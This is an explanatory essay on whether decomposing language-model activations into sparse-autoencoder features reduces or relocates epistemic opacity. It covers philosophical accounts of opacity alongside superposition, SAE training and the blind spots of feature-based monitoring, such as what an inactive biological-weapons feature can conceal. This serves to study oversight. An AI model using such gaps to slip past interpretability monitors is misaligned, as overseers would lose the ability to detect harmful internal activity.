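# Does decomposing a neural network's activations into features reduce its opacity or relocate it?

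## What is opaque about a language model whose every number can be read?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how neural networks behave by studying their internal parts. One family of their tools, dictionary methods, rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of many "features", most of which can be given a short label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code". Whether this makes the model less opaque is partly a question for philosophy. Under Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition of epistemic opacity, a term used in the philosophy of computer simulation, a process is opaque to someone who does not know all the elements of it that matter for judging its result. Language models are an odd case because the people who run them can look up every number inside.

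### What engineers can read

A language model is a very long calculation that turns a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. The text enters as lists of numbers, which pass through a stack of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, then adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sums, such as turning every negative sum into zero. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as one output of such a weighted sum. A layer with 512 neurons therefore produces a list of 512 numbers for each piece of input, and that list is the layer's activation. One can picture it as a point in a 512-dimensional space, where a direction is a mix of neurons in fixed proportions.

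The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, while the activations change with every word. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) explains, researchers start with random weights, have the model predict the next word in a huge body of text, and use a separate algorithm to adjust the weights after each attempt so that the right word becomes slightly more likely. This process takes trillions of attempts and sets billions or even trillions of weights. Printed in 14-point type, 200 billion of them would cover about 46 square miles, roughly the area of San Francisco, according to SBS's *City-Sized Minds* (2026).

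The company that trained a language model can read any weight, record every neuron while the model answers a question, and silence some neurons and run the question again. Neuroscientists don't have that kind of access to a brain. Yet Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* says that "we don't understand why those mathematical operations result in the behaviors we see".

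Suppose a model answers "Sacramento" to a question about state capitals. A list of the billions of multiplications that produced the answer would be a true and complete account of it, but nobody could tell from the list which multiplications mattered, what they have in common with the ones behind some other answer, or what the model would do with a slightly different question. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard by which people understand how a network decides when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it. Running the model again also predicts its output, but only by repeating the calculation.

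In one of their examples, researchers could read every weight in a small network without knowing what method it used. The network had been trained to do modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock face. It had learned a strategy based on the Fourier transform, a way of rewriting numbers as combinations of waves, instead of adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect.

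Experiments on a model's internals do not always make clear how it works. Quanta Magazine describes cases where researchers had strong evidence that a model stored a concept in one place, yet could change the model's knowledge of it by editing somewhere else. In other cases, they switched off one component and other components took over its function.

### Why single neurons explain so little

The obvious approach is to examine the neurons one at a time and record what each responds to, and this sometimes works. Researchers found neurons in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that respond to curves and little else. Such specific neurons seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a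 website) and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron with several unrelated meanings polysemantic. Someone who sees the neuron in this example active learns only that the text is one of four very different things, and has to consult other, equally ambiguous neurons to determine which.

Larger models seem to have the same problem. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) inspected 50 randomly chosen neurons of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released that year, and found that the typical neuron was active in several unrelated contexts. Studying bigger units doesn't help either. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads, the components that carry information between words, also mix meanings, and they consider whole layers too coarse.

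The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked out in detail. On this hypothesis a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons. It can do so because each property gets its own direction, spread over many neurons, instead of a neuron to itself. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The cost is interference: when one property is present, the activation looks as if several others were faintly present too. The network can live with this so long as only a few properties are present at any one time. (Elhage and colleagues call these properties "features". In a dictionary method the word refers to a direction that the method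 has learned, and whether such a direction is also a unit the network uses is an open question.)

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the idea with colours. They represent red, green and blue by three arrows of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Any mixture of the three is then a point in the plane, but some different mixtures land on the same point because equal amounts of all three colours cancel out. For example, a dark red made of only one third red coincides with a salmon made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue. If no colour may contain more than two of the three ingredients, every point stands for exactly one colour. Three ingredients then fit into two dimensions, but colours that need all three, such as salmon and white, can no longer be represented.

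Elhage and colleagues found that networks can learn arrangements of this kind. They trained small networks to compress five properties, some more important than others, into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the properties were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied a simplified setting where each property is either present or absent. They proved that a layer with *d* neurons can hold *n* properties, with *n* much larger than *d*, and still allow correct recovery of which ones are present, with high probability. The proof requires that the directions are well spread and that the number of properties present at once stays below roughly *d* / log *n*.

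None of this proves that a commercial language model works that way. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what carries over from their toy networks to real ones, and Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis is true or merely useful.

Neurons can also acquire several meanings without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron comes on only for A, the network predicts the right word for A but must divide its probability equally among three words the rest of the time. Its average error, on the measure used to train language models, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron comes on for both A and B, the network always divides its probability between two words, and the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.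 Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Partly for this reason, Bricken and colleagues gave up on their hope of building networks free of polysemantic neurons.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped develop this account, challenged all of it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers misread the classic evidence. His main case is InceptionV1, which has a famous neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review. Cammarata blames the hard-to-interpret neurons in the network's later layers on flaws in its architecture and on weak tools. He reports that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret. He extends the claim to most neurons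 in models of up to trillions of parameters, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

The reception was mixed. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the idea little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. It is hard to see what citations, HTTP requests and Korean text could have in common, but nobody had noticed the V in the cats and the cars either. If Cammarata is right, the case for learning a separate dictionary is much weaker. Readers of a long list of labelled neurons would still have to work out how far to trust the labels and what to do with so many of them.

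### Reduced or relocated?

A dictionary method assumes superposition and tries to undo it by learning a large set of directions and writing each activation as a sum of a few of them, in the hope that each direction will have a single meaning. Overseers, who check that a model is not doing or preparing to do something harmful, would like to watch for particular features while the model runs and turn down the dangerous ones. They have more reason to want this than they did a few years ago, because Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves overseers less to read.

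Decomposing a model's activations into features reduces its opacity, rather than relocating it, if less that matters remains unknown or not understood. A test of this would show two people the same answer from the same model, and give one the raw activations and the other the labelled features. The person with the features should be able to say what the answer depended on, or predict how the model will respond to an untried prompt, more accurately than the other person. Experiments on the model itself have to confirm this accuracy, because a plausible story about the features would satisfy a reader whether or not it was true.

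The rewriting *relocates* opacity if the reader must now know or trust some other process instead. The test is to suppose that this other process has failed. For example, the dictionary may have learned misleading directions, or the language model that writes the labels may have described them badly. If the reader would then misjudge the model being studied, and could notice the failure only by relying on the process that failed, the opacity has moved to that process.

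A method can meet the tests for both reducing opacity and relocating it, since a reader may learn a great deal about a model while relying on a labelling procedure that nobody understands. A method that met only the test for relocation would be worse than useless to an overseer, because it would make them feel better informed when they weren't.

The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature of Claude 3 Sonnet is one of about 34 million directions that Templeton and colleagues learned from the activations of a layer halfway through the model. Someone who reads the label and sees the feature strongly active can tell that the text at that point is almost certainly about the bridge, which they could never have learned from the list of numbers. The highest activations in the researchers' sample were essentially all references to the bridge, and not only in English. The feature was the most active, on average,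 when the model read the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the features had been learned from text alone. The feature affects what the model writes, too. When Templeton and colleagues held it at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

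The reader still has to take a lot on trust. The label fits the feature's strong activations, but weaker ones also occur on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and various monuments. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, argues that most of the time when the feature is active the text has nothing to do with the bridge, so the name gives "a false sense of security". Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to mean little, and point out that the strongest ones have the most influence on what the model does. That is a fair reply as long as the reader sees the activation's strength as well as the label.

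Templeton and colleagues measured how well the label fits by having another language model, Claude 3 Opus, score roughly a thousand activations on a scale from 0 to 3, and they checked a number of the scores by hand. A reader who relies on the result is therefore relying mostly on Opus. The label also describes what activates a feature. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) stress in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that the usual labelling procedure uses samples of text and ignores the feature's effect on the model's behaviour, which can only be found through separate experiments.

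The most awkward gap for oversight is in the evidence on how reliably the feature activates when a text *is* about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure and, beyond the Wikipedia check, left it to later work. Missing a mention of the bridge does no harm, but an overseer who watches the same dictionary's feature for biological weapons needs to know what it means when that feature is inactive. The bridge is also a favourable case. Templeton and colleagues picked it because its meaning was straightforward, and they warn that it does not represent the other features in the dictionary.

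## What separates essential opacity from practical opacity?

Philosophers developed the concept of epistemic opacity by thinking about computer simulations, which calculate step by step how a model of something, such as the climate, changes over time. A scientist who runs a simulation chooses the starting conditions and sees the result, but there are too many calculations in between for her to follow. Philosophers disagree about what she is missing, and so about what would make the simulation less opaque to her.

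### Humphreys's definitions

In his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, Paul Humphreys called the link between a simulation's starting state and its final state opaque because people cannot directly inspect and verify most of the steps in between (quoted in Beisbart 2021, *Opacity thought through*). That wording does not specify who is inspecting. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) made opacity relative to a person X and a time t. A process is opaque to X at t if X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at t. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

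These definitions make opacity relative to the knower. The same process can be opaque to a student but not to her teacher, or opaque to the student in September but not in June. What counts as relevant can also vary. In Humphreys's example, one reader of a mathematical proof needs a certain step as part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to include. The definition of essential opacity doesn't mention a time, because it concerns limits set by the knower's nature, which doesn't change between September and June. If all humans share the limit that makes a process opaque, the process is essentially opaque to all of them.

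Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had argued that simulations pose hardly any new philosophical problems. Humphreys replied that philosophers had nearly always treated science as something that humans do and check. Computers now reach scientific results by methods that exceed human abilities, yet humans still have to understand and evaluate those methods. He called this problem the "anthropocentric predicament". Large research teams raise a similar problem, since no single member understands the whole project. But Humphreys thinks simulations are opaque for a very different reason, which is that most of them run calculations too fast and too complex for any group of people to reproduce or understand.

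### Why ordinary human limits count as essential

Humphreys treats the opacity of simulations as essential for humans, not merely practical, even though there is no contradiction in the idea of a person who checks every calculation in a climate simulation. That person would need an enormous memory and a very long life, and Humphreys argues that a being with unlimited memory and speed would not be human. In a later remark, which Durán and Formanek (2018) quote in *Grounds for Trust*, he says that humans cannot in principle have unlimited memory or speed, just as they cannot in principle see atoms. In 2009 he had already dismissed as a "philosophical fantasy" the idea of a future computer that calculates everything in no time. He also gave an example of researchers learning which idealisations to drop, pointing to economists who had stopped modelling people as perfectly rational.

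His definition leaves "impossible" undefined, and Durán and Formanek consider several readings. If it meant logically impossible, almost nothing would be essentially opaque. If it meant impossible given the essence of a human being, we would need to know what that essence is, which philosophers have disputed since Aristotle. If it meant physically impossible, the answer would depend on the choice of physical theory. They settle on a common-sense reading: a task is impossible for humans if people with finite time, space and mental capacity cannot do it.

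Humphreys's essential opacity depends on what finite people can do in practice. One could therefore call it "practical" too, because it comes from shortages of time and memory. To avoid confusion, practical opacity from here on means only opacity that more time, better tools or more people could remove. Opacity is essential for a given knower when no such help would be enough to remove it.

Whether a simulation is essentially or only practically opaque can depend on who is checking it. Suppose that it performs a trillion calculations and that a person can check one every second without a break. One person would need nearly 32,000 years to check them all, but a million people could finish in about 12 days. The simulation is essentially opaque to any one person, but only practically opaque to a large enough organisation. If it performed a billion billion calculations, all eight billion people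 on Earth would need about four years to check them, and the simulation would be essentially opaque to humanity for most purposes.

Even a feasible check can come too late. Humphreys notes that a weather model would be useless for prediction if it took a million years to run. Crooked Timber (2026) includes the same concern in its paraphrase of his definition, which depends on whether the responsible person can survey the steps "in a timely manner".

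Tools make the boundary harder to draw. People cannot see atoms unaided, but they can learn a great deal about them with instruments. If a scientist and her computer count as one knower, much that is essentially opaque to the scientist alone may be only practically opaque to the pair. Beisbart raises this possibility, citing Humphreys's 2004 book among other sources, and leaves it open.

Humphreys describes one way the opacity could disappear without any change in human nature. Scientists often simulate because nobody has a formula that solves the model's equations directly. If mathematicians found such formulas, he argues, the relation between the model and its application would no longer be opaque. People could then follow the process that produces the result. Essential opacity therefore belongs to a particular way of getting a result, and another way of getting the same result may not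 have it.

### From knowing to checking

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek want to show that scientists can be justified in believing a simulation's results even when the simulation is opaque. To do this, they need a clearer account of what a person doesn't know when a process is opaque to them, so they rewrite Humphreys's definition of opacity piece by piece.

They begin with the "epistemically relevant elements". They argue that one can treat a process with such elements as a justification, meaning an argument from premises to a conclusion, and not only as a series of events. In a simulation, the premises are the starting conditions and the model's assumptions, and the conclusion is the result. The relevant elements are the steps of this argument, so a process is opaque to someone who does not know all of them.

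Durán and Formanek next replace "know" with having access to the steps and being able to "survey" the justification. A person may lack access to a step because the computer produces and discards its intermediate results too fast for her, or because she cannot remember so many. She may also have access to every step but be unable to check them all against the rules, in which case she cannot survey the justification. They take this idea from the philosophy of mathematics, where it became prominent in the debate over the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem. They define a justification as surveyable if it is finite in length and can be checked in finite time. Every completed computer run is finite, so the definition excludes nothing until someone specifies how much time a given knower has. They accept this, and say that the amount depends on the knower.

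In Durán and Formanek's final version, a process is opaque to X at t if X at that time "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all the steps of the justification. Taken literally, the "and" means that both conditions must hold, so a process would not be opaque to someone who had access to every step but couldn't survey them all. Durán and Formanek can't mean this, because they stress that full access would usually not be enough. Their definition of essential opacity avoids the problem by requiring that it be impossible for X to both have access to the steps and be able to survey them, so a failure of either is sufficient. The difference would matter little for many simulations, where people lack both, but it matters for language models, because the engineers who run them have access to every number.

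The number of steps someone has to check depends on what they already understand. Durán and Formanek give the example of a half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits. Someone who has never studied the circuit would have to trace the signals through its logic gates. Someone who knows how it works can take its output as justified without checking its insides, so the whole circuit counts as one step. Durán and Formanek then imagine a programmer who understands all of a computer's hardware, including the processor's logic circuits, and writes a machine-code program that displays "hello world". Its execution is not opaque to her, because she can justify everything that happens. With a much longer program, she would understand the parts equally well but run out of time to check every step.

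The example sets a demanding standard for treating a part as a single step, because the knower must already understand the half-adder. If she had only heard that engineers call it an adder, she would know its name but have no justification for its output, and someone could mislead her by secretly replacing it with a faulty circuit.

Durán and Formanek accept that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans. They therefore drop the requirement that scientists survey a process before believing its results, and rely instead on evidence that the process is reliable. They call this position computational reliabilism.

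### Checking every step without understanding

Claus Beisbart doubts that Humphreys's definition is clear enough to show that simulations are opaque. Knowing an element of a process might mean knowing that it exists, what it does, what its inputs and outputs are, or whether its output is correct. The definition also leaves unclear which elements are relevant. Beisbart points out that if relevance depends on the knower's interests, a process would stop being opaque to anyone who didn't care about its details.

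He adds a dilemma about how finely to divide the process. One climate simulation he discusses covers 400 years in half-hour steps, about seven million in all. If the elements are large, such as the solution of a set of equations for one moment of simulated time, each seems relevant. But a scientist can easily know something about them, because there are comparatively few and their outcomes appear in the output she examines. If the elements are as small as single additions, there are far too many for anyone to know, but it is doubtful that each one matters for judging the result. Scientists use instruments without knowing much about how they work, and they may be able to ignore most additions as well. Either way, the simulation would not meet Humphreys's definition of opacity.

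Beisbart thinks Durán and Formanek escape the dilemma. On their version, knowing a step means checking that it is correct. However scientists divide the simulation, they cannot check the whole process, because they cannot check large pieces by hand and cannot get through all the small ones.

He objects that their version captures too little. Under it, a simulation is opaque only in that nobody can confirm by hand that the program has solved its equations correctly. Simulation scientists know this problem well and handle it by testing whether the program reproduces known solutions. People who call a simulation opaque usually mean more than this.

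Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows all the relevant details of a simulation's calculations and has checked every one. Susan may know that a variable rose above 1 at a certain step, and that it stood above 0.8 one step earlier, when two other variables each stood above 0.1. She may still not see that these earlier values are the *reason* for the later one, or be able to tell what would have happened if one of the calculations had gone wrong. The simulation is fully transparent to her under Durán and Formanek's definition, yet she could not explain its result.

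The example only requires that checking and explaining be different achievements, though it may seem odd that someone with Susan's powers would miss such a simple connection. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on this difference. Weinberg imagined a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water. Its owner would have a mountain of computer tape but no way to recognise in it the things that interest people about water, such as turbulence and temperature.

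### Opacity as difficulty

Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the extent that it is difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. He rejects defining opacity as just a lack of knowledge, because a person may not know something she could easily look up. He also rejects a definition that requires knowledge to be impossible, because nobody could then overcome opacity.

His main example is a simulation with HadCM3, a British climate model, which predicted that the global average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. One could try to explain this number through the electrical states of the computer's hardware or through the individual calculations, but both explanations are too complicated for a human to know. A third explanation, in the terms of the climate model, consists of the starting state of the oceans and atmosphere, the laws by which they change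 in the model, and the fact that the program works as intended. Scientists can know all of this, although the last part takes considerable testing.

In this sense, scientists can know fairly easily why the prediction is 0.44 metres. Understanding why is much harder because, on the account Beisbart adopts, it includes the ability to reason about slightly different cases. A scientist who understood the prediction could say how it would change if the model treated clouds differently, or which changes would have produced 0.32 metres instead. For a model as complicated as HadCM3, hardly anyone can do this unaided.

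Scientists can change the treatment of clouds and run the simulation again. Beisbart replies that this can take enough computing time to make understanding difficult, which is all his definition requires. He grants that researchers who run many variations can develop a feel for the model. They may learn, for example, that raising a certain quantity leads to more rain, but usually not how much more.

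Beisbart measures difficulty for average scientists who have built a simulation and run it for the first time, excluding those who have since come to understand it much better through long practice. By this definition, months of study would help a scientist overcome a simulation's opacity without making the simulation less opaque. To reduce its opacity, someone would have to change the simulation or, presumably, provide a tool that made the next scientist's work easier from the start.

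### Degrees and shifts

Humphreys's definitions look like yes-or-no tests, though he remarks that readers could easily construct definitions of partial and full opacity. San Pedro (2020), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees on Humphreys's own terms. The same process can be more opaque to one person than to another, and less opaque to either after a month of study. Essential opacity also comes in degrees, but people can reduce it only until they reach the limit of what beings like them can know about the process.

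San Pedro illustrates this with a swinging pendulum. If θ is the angle of the pendulum, L its length and g the acceleration due to gravity, the equation of motion is

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0.

Standard methods don't give a formula that solves this equation for swings of any size, so scientists simulate the motion numerically. For small swings, however, an expert knows that sin θ is almost equal to θ. Substituting θ for sin θ gives an equation with a simple solution, θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t), where θ₀ is the release angle. Anyone who knows the mathematics can follow every step of the derivation. San Pedro concludes that expert knowledge can reduce the opacity of a simulation and, in favourable cases, remove it.

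The new process is useful for a narrower range of swings than the old one. The approximation overstates the pull back towards the centre by less than 0.2% at 6 degrees, but by 57% at 90 degrees, so the simulation of large swings remains as opaque as before. San Pedro recognises this kind of drawback and warns that simplifying a model may make people less certain that it is right.

San Pedro also considers the objection that the opacity has only moved from the calculation to the experts' knowledge. Experts may be unable to explain why they chose a certain simplification, and everyone else then has to trust their judgement. He leaves open how often this happens. The pendulum seems a poor example, since any student can calculate the approximation's error at each angle. The objection is stronger in climate modelling, where experts often replace a process such as cloud formation with a simplified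 rule.

### Limits that are not the knower's

Everyone discussed so far explains opacity at least partly by what people cannot know, check or understand. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that this leaves out some cases, because computer simulations and machine learning can be opaque in ways that neither arise from a knower's limitations nor respond to changes in them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised February 2026), he also complains that opacity in Humphreys's basic sense tells us little about a technology. For example, many people don't know how printers bind books, but that tells us little about bookbinding.

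The encyclopedia also describes an argument about software that could support him. Programs contain many instructions of the form "if this, do that; otherwise, do something else". Each one can double the number of paths a run might take, so 30 can produce more than a billion paths, and 300 can produce more than there are atoms in the observable universe. According to the argument, testing a sample of paths reveals little about the rest, because software errors don't follow the patterns that ordinary statistics assumes. Even a being with a far better memory than ours, or a far faster computer, couldn't test them all.

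This shows that some obstacles don't depend on specifically human weaknesses, but it doesn't quite show that they are independent of what the knower knows. Nobody can examine every whole number either, as Durán and Formanek observe, yet mathematicians prove statements about all of them with methods such as induction. A programmer may likewise be able to prove something about every path at once, even though there are too many to check one by one.

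Alvarado and San Pedro also disagree about how the two kinds of opacity are related. San Pedro treats essential opacity as a special case of ordinary opacity, which is logically correct, since someone who cannot know a thing does not know it. According to the encyclopedia, Alvarado considers essential opacity a different kind because it comes from the knower's nature rather than her circumstances. Alvarado's distinction is more useful to anyone who hopes to remove opacity. Training may help people understand a process that humans are able to follow, but if humans cannot follow it, they need a different process or a different way of judging the result.

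### What would count as a reduction

Suppose a climate team builds a program that sorts its simulation's calculations into a few hundred groups, gives each group a name such as "heat taken up by the southern oceans", and shows how much each contributed to the predicted rise in sea level.

On a strict reading of Humphreys's basic definition, the simulation stays opaque to the team until they know every relevant element. If opacity can be partial, the simulation becomes less opaque with each relevant element they learn from the display. But the full calculation remains essentially opaque, because the team is still human and the computer still runs the same calculation. To remove that essential opacity, they would need to obtain the prediction by a process they could follow from start to finish.

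San Pedro could accept that the display lowers the degree of opacity, but his worry about experts applies equally to the program that sorts and names the groups. If nobody on the team knows how the program does this, some of the opacity may have moved into it. If Alvarado is right, there may also be opacity that the display cannot reduce, because a tool that compensates for the team's limited time and memory helps only where those limits are the cause. He would particularly want to know whether the display helps the team find out how the simulation fails, which, according to the encyclopedia, is where he thinks opacity matters most.

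Durán and Formanek's disagreement with Beisbart is the sharpest. For Durán and Formanek, a named group can count as a single step only if the team can justify what happens inside it, as the programmer can with the half-adder. If the team can do this for all of the groups, a few hundred steps may replace billions and the simulation may become surveyable. Beisbart would ask whether the display makes it easier to explain why the prediction is 0.44 metres and what would have made it 0.32. A team that used the display to correctly predict the effect of a new treatment of clouds, and for the right reasons, would have made progress against opacity in Beisbart's sense, but not in Durán and Formanek's if it still could not check the calculations in any of the groups.

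## How do dictionary methods split activations into features?

Researchers who study language models use sparse autoencoders to convert the activation of one layer into a short list of features, each with a number for how active it is. They don't specify the features in advance. The autoencoder receives only lists of numbers, not the text, so the features have to be labeled afterward.

### The sparse autoencoder

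An autoencoder is a small network that learns to output a copy of its own input. Ronge and colleagues explain that an ordinary autoencoder has a narrow middle layer, so it can copy well only by finding structure that lets it compress the input. A sparse autoencoder has a middle layer much wider than the activation, but limits how many of that layer's units are active at once. Each unit is a feature. Some researchers call it a "latent" instead, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) does, to leave open whether the original network also uses it.

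Let the activation x be a list of d numbers, and let the dictionary have n features, with n much larger than d. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the basic design, which they take from Bricken and colleagues. In slightly simplified notation it is

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

The top line is the encoder. It first subtracts b_d, a fixed list of numbers, from the activation x, so that the features describe how x differs from this baseline. W_e is a table of weights with one row for each feature. The encoder scores each feature by multiplying its row by this difference, number by number, and adding up the products. It then adds b_e, which raises or lowers each score by a fixed amount, and ReLU turns negative scores into zero. The result, f, lists the activity of all n features.

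The decoder, on the bottom line, rebuilds the activation from the features. Each column of W_d is a direction in the activation's space, and together the columns form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activity, sums the results and adds back the baseline to produce the reconstruction, x̂.

Training adjusts the weights and baselines to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a very large sample of activations:

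L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The squared error ‖x − x̂‖² measures how far the copy is from the original. Without it, the autoencoder could minimize the loss by keeping every feature at zero. The other term penalizes total feature activity, because otherwise the features could copy the activations perfectly and still be useless. For example, 1,024 features are enough to copy a layer of 512 neurons perfectly if each neuron gets one feature for how far it is above its baseline and another for how far it is below, but these features would just rename the neurons.

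The number λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder should give up for less activity. Templeton and colleagues used λ = 5 for Claude 3 Sonnet, but they say they don't know how to make this trade-off or how to tell whether they made it well.

### An activation with two exact accounts

Suppose an activation has two numbers, x = (1.2, 1.6), and the baseline is zero. The dictionary has three directions, all of length 1: d₁ = (1, 0), labeled "bridge"; d₂ = (0, 1), labeled "San Francisco"; and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), labeled "Golden Gate Bridge".

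Both 2 × d₃ and 1.2 × d₁ + 1.6 × d₂ equal x = (1.2, 1.6) exactly, so the squared error is zero for both and doesn't favor either account. The total activity is 2 with d₃ and 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8 with d₁ and d₂, so the loss is lower with d₃. Mixtures such as d₃ + 0.6 × d₁ + 0.8 × d₂ also rebuild x, in this case with a total activity of 2.4. No mixture can have a lower total activity than d₃ alone, because x is 2 units from the origin and no path made of these directions can be shorter than the straight line.

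The comparison is fair only because the directions have the same length. If training could make d₁ and d₂ ten times longer, activities of 0.12 and 0.16 would give the same reconstruction, and the penalty would fall to a tenth. Templeton and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each feature's activity by the length of its direction before adding up the penalty. For *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of dictionaries from Google, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) instead reset every direction to length 1 after each training step.

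If we remove d₃ from the dictionary, the only exact description left is 1.2 × d₁ + 1.6 × d₂, so a reader who had seen "Golden Gate Bridge" now sees "bridge" and "San Francisco". The activation and everything the language model does with it stay the same, because we have changed only the list of directions available to describe it.

Accurate reconstruction therefore does not settle how to divide an activation into features. The penalty favors one of the accounts, but researchers chose that rule, and the model may not follow it. Suppose later layers of the model use "bridge" and "San Francisco" separately, and the two often occur together in the training text. The loss would still be lower with the combined feature. McDougall and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders merge independent features in toy models to reduce the number that are active. They list whether this also happens in real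 models as an open problem.

A dictionary can be accurate and sparse without being informative. In the two-number example, a dictionary could have 360 directions, one for each degree of the circle. It would describe any activation with a single feature and almost no error, but that feature would only indicate the activation's direction. Gao and colleagues similarly call an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

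Researchers hope that a dictionary of practical size with a low loss will also have features that people can understand. Templeton and colleagues found that this was usually true. But when they changed the shape of the penalty on feature activity, the standard measures improved while the features became harder to interpret, and they could not identify why.

The equations also assume that each feature is a single direction. Engels (2025), in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, found that language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle and use this circle when they calculate. A circle needs at least two dimensions, so a dictionary has to use several separate features to rebuild the points on it, and the list of features doesn't show that these belong together.

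### Counting active features instead

A penalty on total activity has a side effect called shrinkage, in which the autoencoder underestimates every active feature on every input. In the example, let λ be 0.4. With d₃ at its correct activity of 2, the loss is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. If the activity drops to 1.8, the squared error rises to 0.04 but the penalty falls to 0.72, so the loss falls to 0.76. Templeton and colleagues believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their dictionaries.

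Gao and colleagues avoid shrinkage with a rule called TopK. The encoder calculates a score for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. This limits how many features are active, so the loss is just the squared error, with no penalty. Suppose the encoder in the example scores each feature by how far x extends along its direction, which gives 1.2, 1.6 and 2. ReLU would keep all three and rebuild (2.4, 3.2), which is twice x, so the encoder would have to learn different weights. TopK with k = 1 keeps only d₃, at 2, and rebuilds x exactly.

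To check that TopK removes shrinkage, Gao and colleagues took trained autoencoders, fixed which features were active on each input, and searched for the activities that gave the best copy. These were higher on average than the encoder's own activities with the older design, but not with TopK.

TopK uses the same number of features for every input, however simple or complex, which Gao and colleagues consider probably not ideal. A variant called BatchTopK fixes the total number of active features across a batch, so some inputs can have more than others.

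JumpReLU, which McDougall and colleagues use, gives each feature its own threshold. A score above the threshold passes through unchanged, and a score below it becomes zero. The penalty now applies to the *number* of active features:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features with fᵢ > 0).

A feature adds the same amount to the penalty whether its activity is 0.5 or 50, so the penalty no longer pushes active features down. Counting active features makes training harder, though, because training proceeds by tiny adjustments, and a tiny change to a threshold usually doesn't change the count. McDougall and colleagues therefore use an approximation to work out which way to move the thresholds. They also choose a target count and make the penalty grow with the square of the distance from it.

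The number of active features is then only an average and depends on the text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used Wikipedia articles to test dictionaries from Google's earlier Gemma Scope release. One dictionary with a nominal 36 active features averaged 38.3, and another with a nominal 70 averaged 76.1. Both left about a fifth of the variation in the activations unexplained.

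These rules affect what an overseer can conclude when a feature is at zero. Under TopK, a feature for biological weapons can be at zero because the text has nothing to do with weapons, or because k other features had higher scores. Under JumpReLU, the score may have been just below the threshold. The overseer could look up the score the feature had before it was set to zero, but the list of active features would not show it.

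### How large the dictionaries are

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The largest contains the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature. They took the activations from the model's residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, which is a word or part of a word.

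Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it stayed at zero over a sample of 10 million tokens. By this test, about 2% of the features in the smallest of their three dictionaries were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with roughly 12 million working features. Some of the dead features may be rare, since a feature for something that comes up once in a hundred million tokens would probably stay at zero throughout the sample.

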